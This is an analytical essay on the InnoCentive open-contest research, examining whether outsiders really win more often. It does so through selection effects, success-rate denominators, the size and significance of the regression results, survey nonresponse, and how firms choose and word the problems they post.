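# What Outsider Win Rates in Open Problem-Solving Contests Show: Selection Effects and Fair Denominators

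## What is broadcast search, and what is claimed about outsiders?

Broadcast search means publishing a problem and paying for a solution from anyone who chooses to try. The longitude prize is the classic case. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the prize board, thought only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, built a clock that solved the problem.

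Firms now do something similar with research problems that their own laboratories could not solve. InnoCentive, now part of Wazoku, grew out of an internet incubator at the drug maker Eli Lilly and opened in June 2001 as a marketplace for such problems. One finding about its contests is that people seemed to do better the further a problem lay from their own field. Writers well beyond management research now cite this as evidence that outsiders (people from outside the problem's field) have an edge over insiders (people from within it).

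### How a contest runs

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) describes how the process worked in InnoCentive's early years. Scientists from the firm with the problem, called the seeker, worked with InnoCentive's staff on a two- or three-page statement of the problem, the criteria for a solution, the deadline and the prize. Some statements asked only for a written proposal, such as a formula for a stable and safe injectable placebo. Others required reduction to practice, meaning that entrants had to show by experiment that their solution worked.

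The wording of the problem statement affects who can help. In *The Power of Open Innovation*, NASA's Steve Rader (2022) describes a contest to get grease off potato chips. The problem was posted as removing a viscous fluid from a delicate wafer, and a violinist won by proposing to vibrate the air around the chip at resonant frequencies.

Anyone with internet access can register by giving a name, an email address and a list of scientific interests. They then receive weekly emails about new problems, with a short abstract of each. To read the full statement, they must first accept terms on confidentiality and on the ownership of a winning idea. In the study, about 240 people opened the average statement and about ten submitted a solution. Those who submit are called solvers, whether or not they win. They work separately and do not know who else is trying.

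InnoCentive screens the entries and forwards the ones that meet the requirements. The seeker's scientists then judge them without knowing who wrote them, and the seeker pays one prize, several or none. Only winners transfer the intellectual property in their entries to the seeker. Burke (2011), in *How An Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research*, describes prize contests in general as rewarding "whoever solves it first", but InnoCentive's then chief executive, Dwayne Spradlin, told Hart Energy that its challenges were "not first to the finish line".

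### The claim in its careful form

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and asked each of them to rate one particular problem on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant it was inside their field of expertise, 4 at the boundary and 7 outside. They then compared the answers of winners and losers.

Among people who submitted a solution and answered the survey, those who rated the problem further from their own field won somewhat more often, other recorded differences being equal. This is not direct evidence about people who read a problem statement and gave up, or about specialists who never looked at it. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that people who judged themselves very far from a problem may never have entered, and that success might well fall again at greater distances.

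### Why distance might help

Jeppesen and Lakhani take seriously the objection that a chemist ought to beat a biologist on a chemistry problem, since people mostly solve problems by reusing what they already know. They answer it with two terms from research on problem solving. A *perspective* is how a person represents a problem to themselves, and a *heuristic* is the rule they then use to search for a solution.

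A problem that is awkward from one perspective can be easy from another. The social scientist Scott Page illustrates this with two ways of describing shapes. On ordinary *x* and *y* axes, one side of a rectangle can be the line *x* = 3. Polar coordinates locate a point by its distance *r* from the centre and its angle θ, so the same line is *r* = 3/cos θ. A circle of radius 3 around the centre is simpler in polar coordinates, where it is *r* = 3, than on the ordinary axes, where it is *x*² + *y*² = 9. Someone who knows only one system will find one of these shapes harder to describe than it needs to be.

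Suppose a laboratory has spent years on a problem, using the perspectives and heuristics of its own field. Another person with the same training may well get stuck in the same place, while someone from another field may have a routine method that nobody in the laboratory thought of. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) describe such a case in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, an earlier paper on the same contests. A seeker could not work out the toxicological significance of a pathology found in its research, and leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm had failed to help. A protein crystallographer solved the problem within weeks of its posting, using methods common in her field.

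This looks like transfer more than untutored inspiration, and the survey fits that reading. Some 72.5% of winners said that their solution built partly or wholly on earlier solutions, their own or other people's. (Losers reported much the same, so reuse does not explain who won.)

Other examples are less clear. Four people won prizes for solving the same problem, designing a food-grade polymer delivery system: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin. Their approaches differed, and all were new to the seeker. But the problem seems fairly close to the drug-delivery specialist's own field.

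This explanation is also not enough to support the claim about win rates. Jeppesen and Lakhani accept that a new perspective has to be relevant as well as different, and that any one person is unlikely to solve a given problem. Each additional kind of person raises the chance that *somebody* solves it. That is a good reason to show a problem to many kinds of people, but it does not mean that the average outsider will beat the average insider. That would be true only if the outsiders who decide to enter tend to have something relevant to offer. Jeppesen and Lakhani think this is roughly what happens, because people choose their own problems.

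### How the claim changed in the retelling

The popular wording comes from the 2007 paper, in which Lakhani and colleagues wrote that the further a problem was from the solvers' field, "the more likely they were to solve it". CBS News, relaying a 2008 New York Times story, attributed nearly the same sentence to Lakhani and linked it to the 250 challenges that InnoCentive had solved by then. The study covered 166 problems, most of them unsolved. The journalist David Epstein also uses the sentence in *Range*, a popular book in praise of broad experience, but mentions that the solvers themselves rated how far the problems were from their field.

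Much of the confusion comes from the word "solver", which can mean anyone registered on InnoCentive but, in the researchers' comparison of winners and losers, means someone who submitted an entry. A reader who knows neither usage will probably picture anyone who might take on the problem, and could then take the sentence to mean that a randomly chosen botanist will do better than a chemist at chemistry.

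Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* doesn't mention that distance was self-rated, so it reads like an established fact about two fields. Its example is a "concrete engineer" who solved an oil contamination problem with vibration methods from construction. The contest was in 2007, more than two years after the study period ended. Hart Energy describes the winner, John Davis, as a chemical researcher at Illinois State University, while Burke describes him as a concrete industry chemist. Whether Davis counts as an outsider to a problem about separating oil from water depends on which description one uses.

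Some writers retell the finding carefully, making clear that it is about people who entered the contests and relies on their own rating of how far the problem was from their field. In *Why contests are a smart procurement tool*, a column for US government buyers, Steve Kelman writes that people were more likely to win the more they "characterized the problem" as at the boundary of their field or outside it.

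Burke's version, on the website of the New York Academy of Sciences, departs furthest from the original finding. According to Burke, Lakhani's studies show that winning solutions are most likely to come from people whose expertise is "six disciplines removed from the problem". The survey question used a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the respondent considered the problem outside their field. It did not count disciplines, so a biochemist could in principle answer 7 for a problem in organic synthesis, a neighboring field. The six steps from 1 to 7 may be the source of Burke's number, but that is a guess, since Burke names no paper. Burke also says that success peaks far from the solver's own field, where Jeppesen and Lakhani suspected that it would decline.

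Some retellings make a different claim. Rader's slides cite Jeppesen and Lakhani as saying that people outside the problem's technical domain produce 70% of successful solutions. Big Think's *Innocentive* similarly states, without naming a study, that a "significant majority" of rewarded answers come from outside the discipline. Jeppesen and Lakhani report no such share. The same NASA slide also states that 75% of successful solvers already knew the solution. The nearest figure in the research is the 72.5% who built on earlier work, and more than half of all winners said they had made major modifications to what they started from.

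### What a success rate divides by

Even if the 70% figure were right, it would not show that outsiders do better. A success rate is the number of successes divided by a number of people, attempts or problems, called the denominator, and different denominators give correct answers to different questions. For example, if an InnoCentive problem drew the average crowd and paid a single prize, its winner was one in ten of the people who submitted, one in 240 of those who opened the problem statement, and one in about 80,000 of everyone registered towards the end of the study period.

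It also matters which way round the fraction goes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 outsiders and 10 chemists enter a set of chemistry contests, and that 9 of the outsiders and 3 of the chemists win. The chance that a winner is an outsider is 9 in 12, or 75%. The chance that an outsider wins is 9 in 90, or 10%, while a chemist's chance is 30%. Outsiders take most of the prizes and are still three times less likely to win one. The 75% is their share of wins and the 10% is their win rate, and a simple relation connects the two:

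(outsider wins ÷ insider wins) = (outsider win rate ÷ insider win rate) × (outsider entrants ÷ insider entrants)

In the example, 3 = ⅓ × 9. Rader's 70% gives a left-hand side of about 2.3 (70/30). If outsiders made up half of the entrants, they won 2.3 times as often as insiders. If they made up 70%, the two groups won equally often, and if they made up 90%, outsiders won only about a quarter as often. Rader gives no breakdown of the entrants, so any of the three cases could be true.

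Jeppesen and Lakhani compare chances of winning, which is the right comparison for asking whether outsiders who enter do better. Their comparison is still open to a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how cases got into the data and not from the process under study. Suppose 1,000 chemists and 1,000 physicists see a batch of chemistry problems. A hundred chemists enter, since it takes them only an evening, and 10 win. Only 5 physicists enter, each because the problem resembles something from their own laboratory, and 1 wins. The physicists have the higher win rate among entrants, 20% to 10%, but the chemists have the higher rate among everyone who saw the problems, 1% to 0.1%. Someone who looked only at the entries would wrongly conclude that physicists are better than chemists at solving chemistry problems.

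### Four questions about the statistic

Before the InnoCentive finding can support a general statement about outsiders, four things need an answer.

- **Which problems do firms post?** Most of these had already defeated the seeker's own scientists, so problems that yield easily to insiders were largely missing.
- **How many did anyone solve?** Seekers declared about three in ten solved, which means that all the winners come from a minority of the problems.
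- **Who entered?** People chose for themselves, after reading the statement, and those who expected to fail could simply close it.
- **How did the researchers measure distance?** They asked solvers to rate themselves, on a scale where even Harrison, a clockmaker who won with a clock, would be hard to place.

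## What did the InnoCentive study measure, and how large was the effect?

How much those four questions matter depends partly on the size of the effect, because problems in the data could more easily account for a small gap between outsiders and insiders than a large one. The gap in this study was small, and whether it was statistically significant depends on the version of the analysis.

Three versions of the study use the same survey. Lakhani (2006) analysed it first, in an MIT doctoral thesis titled *The Core and the Periphery in Distributed and Self-Organizing Innovation Systems*. The working paper by Lakhani and colleagues, whose text dates from October 2006, repeats much of that analysis. Jeppesen and Lakhani then reworked the analysis for a 2010 article in *Organization Science*.

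### What the researchers collected

InnoCentive gave researchers access to its records on 166 problems posted by 26 firms in ten countries between June 2001 and January 2005. For each problem, the records included the prize, the discipline, the kind of solution the firm wanted, and who opened the problem statement, submitted a solution and won. They did not include how far each person was from their own field. The researchers had to ask people about their expertise, because the interests people selected when they registered were a poor substitute. Someone can be interested in polymers without being a polymer chemist.

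The researchers sent an online survey to all 993 people who had submitted a solution. The invitation came from InnoCentive's chief scientific officer and reminded each person of one problem they had tried, giving its abstract and a link to the full statement and the person's own entry. Besides the seven-point question about distance, the survey asked how familiar the problem had been, how many hours the person had spent on it, whether they had worked in a team and why they had entered. The survey took about 20 minutes, and people who finished it could enter a draw for gift certificates.

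Of the 993 people contacted, 377 replied and 320 gave complete answers. Thirty-nine of the 320 had won. The averages in the journal article fit 38 winners better, but the difference is too small to matter. About two-thirds of the respondents held doctorates.

InnoCentive had a commercial stake in the findings, and two of the working paper's four authors, Peter Lohse and Jill Panetta, were its employees. The paper discloses this and adds that the two academic authors designed the research, collected the data and did the analysis. According to the disclosure in the journal article, Lakhani joined InnoCentive's scientific advisory board after the analysis was complete. These ties are a reason to read the tables as well as the abstracts, but they are not evidence that the numbers are wrong, and the same authors report plainly that most of the problems went unsolved.

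### How the estimate changed between versions

To isolate the effect of distance, the researchers used regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with one factor while other recorded factors stay fixed. The outcome here was whether the respondent had won. These are the main results for distance, together with two simpler comparisons that adjust for nothing:

| Analysis | People | Result for distance | p-value |
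|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, average ratings | 357 | winners 3.35, non-winners 2.79 | 0.06 |
| Working paper, logit regression | 295 | 0.398 per standard deviation | 0.044 |
| Journal article, raw correlation | 320 | 0.088 | about 0.12 (calculated below) |
| Journal article, probit regression | 320 | 0.087 per scale point | 0.05 |
| Journal article, probit without team entries | 284 | 0.080 per scale point | 0.11 |

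The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if distance and winning were unrelated. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and for distance it was about 1.8 points on the seven-point scale.

The logit coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds of winning, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Since *e* to the power 0.398 is about 1.49, solvers who rated a problem one standard deviation further from their field had about 1.5 times the odds of winning. Lakhani and colleagues report a 10% increase in the probability of winning when a problem lay completely outside the solver's field. They must mean ten percentage points, because going from 1 to 7 on the scale covers more than three standard deviations and implies nearly four times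 the odds, far more than a rise of one-tenth.

That regression also included the solvers' motives. Enjoying the challenge, wanting the money and having free time each predicted winning with a smaller p-value than distance did.

In the journal version, Jeppesen and Lakhani dropped the variables for solvers' motives from the model. They added gender, familiarity with similar problems, a match between the problem's discipline and the solver's selected interests, and a correction for who chose to enter. They also switched from logit to probit, a closely related model. The coefficient on distance was 0.087, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate) of 0.045. An estimate has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, so this one is borderline. Jeppesen and Lakhani label the coefficient significant at the 5% level, but the same effect expressed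 as a change in probability significant only at the 10% level.

About a tenth of the respondents had worked in teams. The survey had not asked about the expertise of the other members, so a team's distance from the problem was unknown. When Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded these 36 respondents, the coefficient barely changed but the p-value rose to 0.11. They attributed the rise to the smaller sample, which seems mostly right, but the result was never secure if excluding so few people could raise the p-value that much.

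The results did hold up when the researchers re-estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, when they accounted for doctorates, and when they limited the analysis to people who had opened one of the 93 problems that the survey covered. They also found no significant upward or downward curve in the effect of distance.

The working paper and the journal article analyse the same set of answers with different control variables, so they do not count as two studies that agree. Both results are close to the threshold.

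### How far apart were winners and losers?

The coefficient of 0.087 is easier to understand if we compare how far from their own field winners and losers said they were, on average. The thesis reports both averages, but the journal article doesn't report them for its final sample of 320. The calculation below reconstructs them from the article's table of summary statistics.

The average distance rating was 2.884, with a standard deviation of 1.794. Winners made up 0.119 of the sample. The correlation between distance and winning was 0.088, on a measure that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship at all. When one of the two variables is a simple yes or no, the correlation fixes the gap between the two groups' averages:

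gap = correlation × standard deviation ÷ √(share of winners × share of non-winners)

gap = 0.088 × 1.794 ÷ √(0.119 × 0.881) ≈ 0.49

The overall average has to balance the two groups according to their size. Winners are the smaller group, so their average lies further from it:

winners: 2.884 + 0.881 × 0.49 ≈ 3.3

non-winners: 2.884 − 0.119 × 0.49 ≈ 2.8

These figures agree well with the 3.35 and 2.79 that Lakhani reports in the thesis for a slightly larger group of respondents.

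The p-value comes from the standard test for a correlation *r* among *n* people:

*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) ÷ √(1 − *r*²) = 0.088 × √318 ÷ √(1 − 0.088²) ≈ 1.58

For a sample of this size, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12. The 95% confidence interval runs from winners being 0.1 points closer to their field than losers to winners being 1.1 points further away.

The best estimate of the difference between winners and losers is half a point on a seven-point scale. Both averages are below 4, the boundary of the respondent's field, so the average winner placed the problem inside their own field, only a little less firmly than the average loser did.

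This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the working paper, where Lakhani and colleagues write that successful solvers solved problems "at the boundary or outside of their fields of expertise". In the journal abstract, Jeppesen and Lakhani are more careful and report only a positive relationship between distance and winning, but they don't give its size or mention that the solvers rated the distance themselves. Someone who read only the abstracts could easily believe the popular version of the claim.

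### Is 3.3% a change in odds or in probability?

Jeppesen and Lakhani write that each additional point on the distance scale raised the *odds* of winning by 3.3%. They seem to have meant the probability, which readers can check using the published equation.

A probit model adds up a score for each person, and the chance of winning is the area under a bell curve to the left of that score. A one-unit increase in a factor changes the chance by roughly the factor's coefficient times the height of the curve at that score. With every factor set to its average value, the score is about 0.21, which corresponds to a 58% chance of winning. The height of the curve there is 0.39, and multiplying it by the coefficient of 0.087 gives 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points, which matches the reported 3.3 allowing for rounding. The odds of winning at the same point rise by about 15%.

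But the 58% baseline chance of winning is far above the actual win rate of 6% (59 of 993 submitters). The high baseline results from the correction for who chose to enter. A probit coefficient changes the probability most when the baseline is near one-half, so the 3.3 points are a poor guide to how much distance helped real entrants.

A straight line through the raw data gives a more realistic estimate, with respondents' chance of winning rising by about 1.6 percentage points for each point of distance. Winners were twice as common in the survey as among all submitters, so if the same half-point gap between winners and non-winners held for all submitters, the slope would be about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who rated a problem 1 would then have had roughly a 4% chance of winning, and someone who rated it 7 roughly a 9% chance.

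Doubling an entrant's chances of winning is not trivial, but it takes a move from one end of the scale to the other, and two entrants typically differed by about two points. Even at the far end, more than nine in ten would have lost.

### Outsiders who know the problem

The relationship had a p-value of 0.12 as a correlation and 0.05 in the regression. Adding control variables made it stronger, although controls often weaken a relationship.

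The reason is probably the control for familiarity. Respondents rated their experience with similar problems from 1 (completely new) to 7 (they had seen the exact problem before). People who felt further from the field tended to find the problem less familiar, with a correlation of −0.41. In the regressions, familiarity has a positive but not statistically significant association with success. If familiarity does help, outsiders' lack of it hides part of any advantage they get from distance, and holding familiarity fixed reveals that part. The number of scientific interests seems to work in a similar way. People with many interests rated problems as further from their field, and they did slightly worse.

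The regression compares two people with equal experience of similar problems, equally many interests and equal hours of work, one of whom considers the problem further from their field. The outsider who does better in this comparison is therefore as familiar with similar problems as the insider, which is probably not what most readers imagine. For the typical outsider, who is less familiar with such problems, the relevant figure is the raw gap of half a point, which isn't significant.

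### Hours of work predicted winning better

Winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on their entries, and non-winners 33. The correlation between hours and winning was 0.216 (p < 0.001), well over twice the correlation for distance. Hours account for nearly 5% of the variation in who won (the square of the correlation), and distance for less than 1%. Hours were also significant at the 1% level in every version of the probit regression.

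The averages are somewhat misleading because a few people reported very long efforts, up to 1,440 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. In the working paper, where the longest was 800 hours, Lakhani and colleagues report a narrower gap, 74 hours versus 36, which was still significant (p = 0.009).

People who spent longer on a problem were more likely to solve it, but this doesn't prove that working longer makes people win, since people with a promising idea have more reason to keep going. The same caution applies to distance, although only the distance finding has become the basis of a popular theory. Hours and distance were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.024), so the outsiders' result isn't just due to outsiders trying harder.

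### Who answered the survey

Roughly two-thirds of the winners answered the survey, compared with 30% of the other submitters, so winners make up 12% of the sample but 6% of all submitters.

This imbalance alone does little to bias the comparison of distances. If winners were more likely to reply whatever their field, the winners who responded would still resemble winners in general, and the same would be true of losers. Win rates in the sample would be too high, but the half-point gap would be about right. The gap could be biased if willingness to reply depended on the combination of winning and distance.

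Differences in who answered the survey could have biased the result in either direction. People who quickly wrote an entry far from their own field and lost may have been unwilling to fill out a 20-minute questionnaire about it. The sample would then have too few losers from distant fields, making distance look more helpful than it was. Winners from other fields may also have been especially willing to describe their success, which would push the result in the same direction. But specialists who won in their own field may have cared most about InnoCentive and its surveys, in which case the sample has too many winning insiders and understates the effect.

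If the winners who answered were typical of all winners, a small difference between the losers who answered and those who didn't would be enough to erase the gap. The 653 losers who didn't answer would need an average distance of about 3.5, compared with 2.8 for the losers who did.

Jeppesen and Lakhani compared respondents with non-respondents and found them similar in gender, in the number of interests they had ticked, in how often those interests matched the problem's discipline, and in the share with Anglo-Saxon names. But respondents had opened more problem statements before (9.9 against 6.0 on average), had tried for smaller prizes, and were less likely to have worked on a problem that required reduction to practice (30% against 46%). The problems that the survey covered had also drawn about four times as many entries as those it missed, and seekers had declared more of them solved.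 The sample therefore leans towards regular users working on popular problems that needed only a written proposal. The earlier working paper compared prizes and problem types for nearly the same group of respondents and reported no significant differences.

None of these checks involves distance, since only people who answered the survey rated it. As a stand-in, Jeppesen and Lakhani used the match between the interests a solver had ticked and the problem's discipline. They found no significant evidence that winners without a match were especially likely to respond (p = 0.386). But among respondents, the match correlated only weakly with the distance rating (−0.097), so we can't learn much from it about who was missing.

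Gender offers a better test of the survey, because the researchers had it for all 993 submitters. Their second main finding was that women were more likely to win. They put the difference at 23.4% in probability, significant at the 1% level, and suggested that women's marginal position in science might give them a fresh view of problems, or that only the most confident women entered. The counts in the article allow a comparison between the survey and the whole population it came from:

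| | Women who won | Men who won | Ratio of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 7 of 32 (22%) | 32 of 288 (11%) | 2.0 |
| All submitters | 9 of 113 (8%) | 50 of 880 (6%) | 1.4 |

Before any adjustment, women in the survey were twice as likely to have won as men. Among everyone who submitted, women were 1.4 times as likely to have won, a difference that could easily be due to chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.33). The survey exaggerated the women's advantage because seven of the nine women who won answered it, but only 25 of the 104 women who lost did.

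Jeppesen and Lakhani had tested for this pattern, found no significant evidence of it (p = 0.329), and took that as reassuring. But only nine women in the entire population had won, so the test had very little chance of detecting it. The distance result comes from the same survey and the same 39 or so winners, and there is no full count to compare it with, so a similar distortion could have gone unnoticed.

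### Rating a problem after the result

Respondents rated their distance from the problem after the contest, sometimes years later, when the winners already knew they had won. Jeppesen and Lakhani rightly point out that the record of who won came from InnoCentive's database, not from the respondents, so nobody could inflate both their distance and their success. But knowing the result could still have influenced how respondents rated their distance.

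Any such bias could run in either direction. A biologist who has just won a prize for a chemistry problem may remember it as further from biology than it seemed at the time, which would exaggerate the effect, or may decide that it was really a biology problem all along, which would hide it. Losers may excuse their failure by saying that the problem was outside their field. If many did, the true gap between winners and losers was larger than the measured one. Having the problem statement and their old entry to hand should have helped people remember the problem, but not necessarily how far from their field it had seemed before they started.

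The survey also asked people who had never won about their most recent entry, but asked people who had won at least once about their most recent *winning* entry, even if they had failed many times before or since. Suppose a chemist entered five contests far from chemistry and lost them all, then entered one in chemistry and won. The data would contain one winning insider and none of the five distant losses. If the chemist had instead won one of the distant contests and lost the other five entries, the data would contain one winning outsider and no losses. The regression therefore describes people who ever won, not the chance that a given attempt succeeds. It also doesn't account for how many times each person had tried. If people who enter often are more willing to stray from their field, they will show up as distant winners partly because they had more chances to win.

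### Winners of one problem, losers of another

The regression pools respondents from 93 problems and compares all the winners with all the losers, including those who worked on problems that nobody solved. It doesn't compare people who tried the same problem, which would be the most natural way to find out whether outsiders do better.

Pooling entrants from different contests can make distance appear to help when it doesn't. In an invented example, ten people enter a contest that is too hard for anyone, and all rate their distance from the problem as 2. Ten others enter an easier contest, all rate their distance as 4, and one wins. The winner's distance is 4, while the 19 losers average just under 3. But within each contest everyone was equally far from the problem, so distance made no difference to who won.

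Jeppesen and Lakhani account for possible similarities among people working on the same problem only when they calculate the uncertainty of their estimates. They don't compare outsiders with specialists within each problem, though with so few winners, such a comparison might have been too imprecise to be useful. Part of the half-point gap could therefore reflect which problems were solvable and whom those problems attracted, rather than an advantage outsiders had over the specialists they competed against.

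## Which problems do firms post, and how does that affect who wins?

Firms chose which problems to post, so the 166 problems in the InnoCentive study were not a random sample of industrial research. Before posting a problem, a firm had to decide against solving it in-house, describe it in two or three pages, agree to reveal it, and expect that somebody elsewhere could solve it. Each step removed some problems, probably a larger share of those that suit specialists than of those that suit outsiders. If so, outsiders could do well in these contests without being better at research problems in general.

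### From the laboratory to the website

The firms' own staff probably removed the most problems, by solving them before they could be posted. Most firms that posted a problem had first tried to solve it in their own laboratories, and Lakhani and colleagues report that some had spent several years on it.

Firms did not post only problems that their own laboratories had failed to solve. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention lack of capacity as another reason to send a problem outside, and Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in a theoretical paper, *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, add that a contest can be cheaper. One entry on the working paper's list of problems offers $90,000 for an efficient way to make a thiabicyclo ethyl ester, while another offers $2,000 for a detailed plan, with references to the literature, for making a compound of the same description. A firm might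 pay $2,000 for a second opinion, or to save a chemist time searching the literature, without having tried and failed to solve the problem itself.

The firm then had to put the problem into words. Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that contests only work for problems with a clear statement and a clear test of success, such as finding longitude to within a given fraction of a degree. A firm can also split a large problem and post one piece, but only if it understands how the pieces interact. Terwiesch and Xu rule out highly complex problems with unclear boundaries, because solving them would take too much coordination between the firm and the solvers. This probably helps outsiders, because firms tend to keep problems in-house when they depend on knowledge that doesn't fit into a three-page problem statement, such as what an engineer learns from running a production line for ten years.

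Some firms also hesitate to reveal what they are working on. InnoCentive kept seekers anonymous, and a few titles on the list give only a number, such as "Challenge #2068". Even so, firms may have withheld their most valuable problems.

A seeker's commercial interest in a problem can also affect how many people try it. *To own or not to own?* (Mazzola, Acur and colleagues, 2018) analysed 729 InnoCentive contests from 2010 to 2016, all of which ended in an award. By then seekers could either acquire the winner's intellectual property or license it. They were more likely to insist on ownership when they wanted reduction to practice, and contests that required ownership drew fewer entries.

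The hardest part to observe is how firms decided which problems outsiders might solve. "We do not know what internal dynamics drove the seeker firms' selection of problems", Jeppesen and Lakhani write. They suggest that firms may have picked problems they considered strategically unimportant or solvable from outside, and they warn against extending the results to every problem a firm faces. Firms may also have got better at choosing. In the working paper, problems from firms that had posted more often before were somewhat more likely to end in an award (p = 0.096), but those firms may just have learned to write clearer problem statements.

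### How seekers choose and word their problems

In *Managerial challenges in open innovation*, Sieg, Wallin and von Krogh (2010) studied seven chemical companies that used the same intermediary, one similar to InnoCentive. Every company had trouble getting its own scientists to work with the intermediary, selecting the right problems, and wording them so that new kinds of solution were possible. If scientists are reluctant to take part, companies may post the problems their scientists are willing to give up, which may not be the ones outsiders could help with most.

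As with the potato chips, the wording of a problem can also let outsiders in or keep them out. A firm that asks for a better catalyst excludes anyone who would have solved the problem without one. Lopez-Vega and colleagues (2016) examined 18 projects in which intermediaries restated the client's problem as a technology need, then connected it to a particular crowd of solvers. Spradlin (2022), in *Are You Solving the Right Problem*, describes a similar service at InnoCentive and says that more than 100 organizations have benefited from it, though Spradlin was the company's chief executive and not a neutral judge.

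All this is still poorly understood. Eight years after their study of the chemical companies, Wallin, von Krogh and Sieg (2018) wrote in *A problem in the making* that little was known about how firms formulate problems for contests.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Solving Complex Problems Through Innovation Contests* (Vrolijk, 2022) gives the most detailed account. It draws on fieldwork between 2016 and 2020 in NASA's Centennial Challenges Program, whose prize purses ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. Vrolijk followed two contests closely, one on 3D-printing habitats for Mars and one on turning carbon dioxide into glucose.

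This office looks for problems on which people from other fields could be useful. One NASA specialist told Vrolijk that they "fight constantly to get outside the known group of people and companies" they normally deal with. The specialists also had active projects on the same topics, so they were not handing over problems they had given up on. NASA was therefore selecting for problems that suit outsiders, but without waiting for its own staff to fail. (These contests often asked teams for working hardware, so they are only a loose guide to InnoCentive's.)

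Vrolijk identified 33 decisions about what solvers would be allowed or encouraged to do, and sorted them into three groups. NASA could *impose* a limit, *incentivize* what it preferred, or *subsume* a range of designs by leaving the choice to solvers and handling the differences itself. For a machine's weight, these would mean setting a maximum, giving extra points for lightness, or accepting any weight. In general, the more the specialists knew about which solutions would work, the stricter they were. But they could also make allowances for solvers' limitations and let them explore freely only when they knew a great deal.

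Rules like these can determine which fields have a chance of winning. The carbon dioxide contest, for example, excluded biological solutions. Plants make glucose from carbon dioxide, so this rule shut out an obvious approach and many of the biologists who might have tried it.

A seeker can't easily correct a poor problem statement during a contest, because changing the rules would be unfair to people who have already started. The seeker may therefore get a good solution to the wrong problem. Solvers can sometimes help by reinterpreting the problem to fit what they know, and Vrolijk found that this led to useful ideas at a NASA citizens' forum on asteroids. An outsider's success or failure therefore depends partly on how the seeker wrote the problem, not only on the outsider's distance from the field.

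### What the 166 problems were

Chemical synthesis accounted for 71 of the 166 problems, or 43%. In a typical one, the seeker specified a molecule and asked for an efficient way to make it. Another 27 were about formulation (combining ingredients into a usable product), 16 about chemical analysis and 13 about polymers. Only 30 were in the life sciences. Seekers required reduction to practice for 58% of all problems and for 70% of the synthesis problems. Solve rates varied widely between disciplines.

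The discipline that a seeker assigns to a problem is not always the one that solves it. This can be true even in synthesis, which has its own methods and where it isn't obvious what a physicist would add. The largest prize on the list, $105,000, was for making a pure form of an unnatural amino acid. The seeker classed the problem as synthesis, but its title includes the word "enzymatic", which suggests that a biochemist might have had the right tools. Jeppesen and Lakhani also cite a case, from Jeff Howe's book *Crowdsourcing*, in which a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a firm had thought was a chemical engineering problem.

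Terwiesch and Xu offer a way of thinking about which problems favour specialists. In their model, the quality of an entry is a sum:

quality = expertise + return on effort + chance

They then consider three kinds of project. In *expertise-based* projects, such as adapting an existing process to a new production site, chance plays no part and people who know more start with an advantage. In *ideation* projects, such as inventing a child-proof medicine container, they assume that everyone is equally capable and nobody knows what the seeker will like. In *trial-and-error* projects, nobody can predict what will work without testing it, so whoever runs the most experiments tends to get the best result.

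A firm's own staff can usually handle expertise-based projects, so the problems left to post should lean towards ideation and trial and error, where specialists have no advantage in the model. That would bring outsiders level with insiders. For outsiders to do *better*, some problems must need expertise that is more common in another field. This is possible in the model because "expertise" means knowledge relevant to the particular problem, whatever field it comes from.

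### What happens to 1,000 problems

An invented example shows how much a firm's own efforts could change the result. Suppose a firm has 1,000 chemistry problems, of which 900 require the methods of chemistry (home-field problems) and 100 require the methods of a different field (other-field problems). Nobody can tell in advance which is which. The firm's staff solve 95% of the home-field problems and 10% of the other-field problems, and the firm posts the rest.

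Two groups then try the posted problems. Outsiders solve 2% of the home-field problems and 30% of the other-field problems. Insiders, who are chemists from outside the firm, solve 20% and 5%, respectively. For simplicity, no two people solve the same problem.

| | Home-field | Other-field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Staff solutions | 855 | 10 | 865 |
| Posted problems | 45 | 90 | 135 |
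| Outsiders' wins | 0.9 | 27 | 27.9 |
| Insiders' wins | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

In this example, outsiders take 27.9 of the 41.4 wins, or about two-thirds, which is close to the unsupported 70% on Rader's NASA slide. 31% of the posted problems are solved, close to the real rate of 29.5%. The match proves nothing, since the example's numbers are invented, but the 70% and 29.5% figures can't rule out a process like this one.

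If outsiders had tried all 1,000 problems and solved each type at the same rate as before, they would have solved 48 (2% of 900 plus 30% of 100), or under 5%. The staff solved 86.5%. Wins in this example are recorded without error or bias, but other-field problems make up 10% of the firm's original problems and 67% of those it posted, because its staff were good at solving the rest.

The same thing happens to win rates. If equal numbers of outsiders and insiders try every problem, outsiders win about twice as often as insiders in the posted contests, but would win only about a quarter as often as insiders across all 1,000 problems.

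The figure of under 5% somewhat underrates outsiders because it is based on the assumption that they would do no better on the problems staff solved than on the leftovers, which are presumably harder. If outsiders could solve 20% of the 855 home-field problems that staff solved, their total would rise to about 20% of the 1,000. To match the staff, they would have to solve nearly 98% of those 855.

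The outsiders' share of the wins is also very sensitive to how good the staff are. This table changes only the percentage of home-field problems that staff solve:

| Staff success on home-field problems | Home-field problems posted | Outsiders' wins | Insiders' wins | Outsiders' share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 36.0 | 94.5 | 28% |
| 80% | 180 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 43% |
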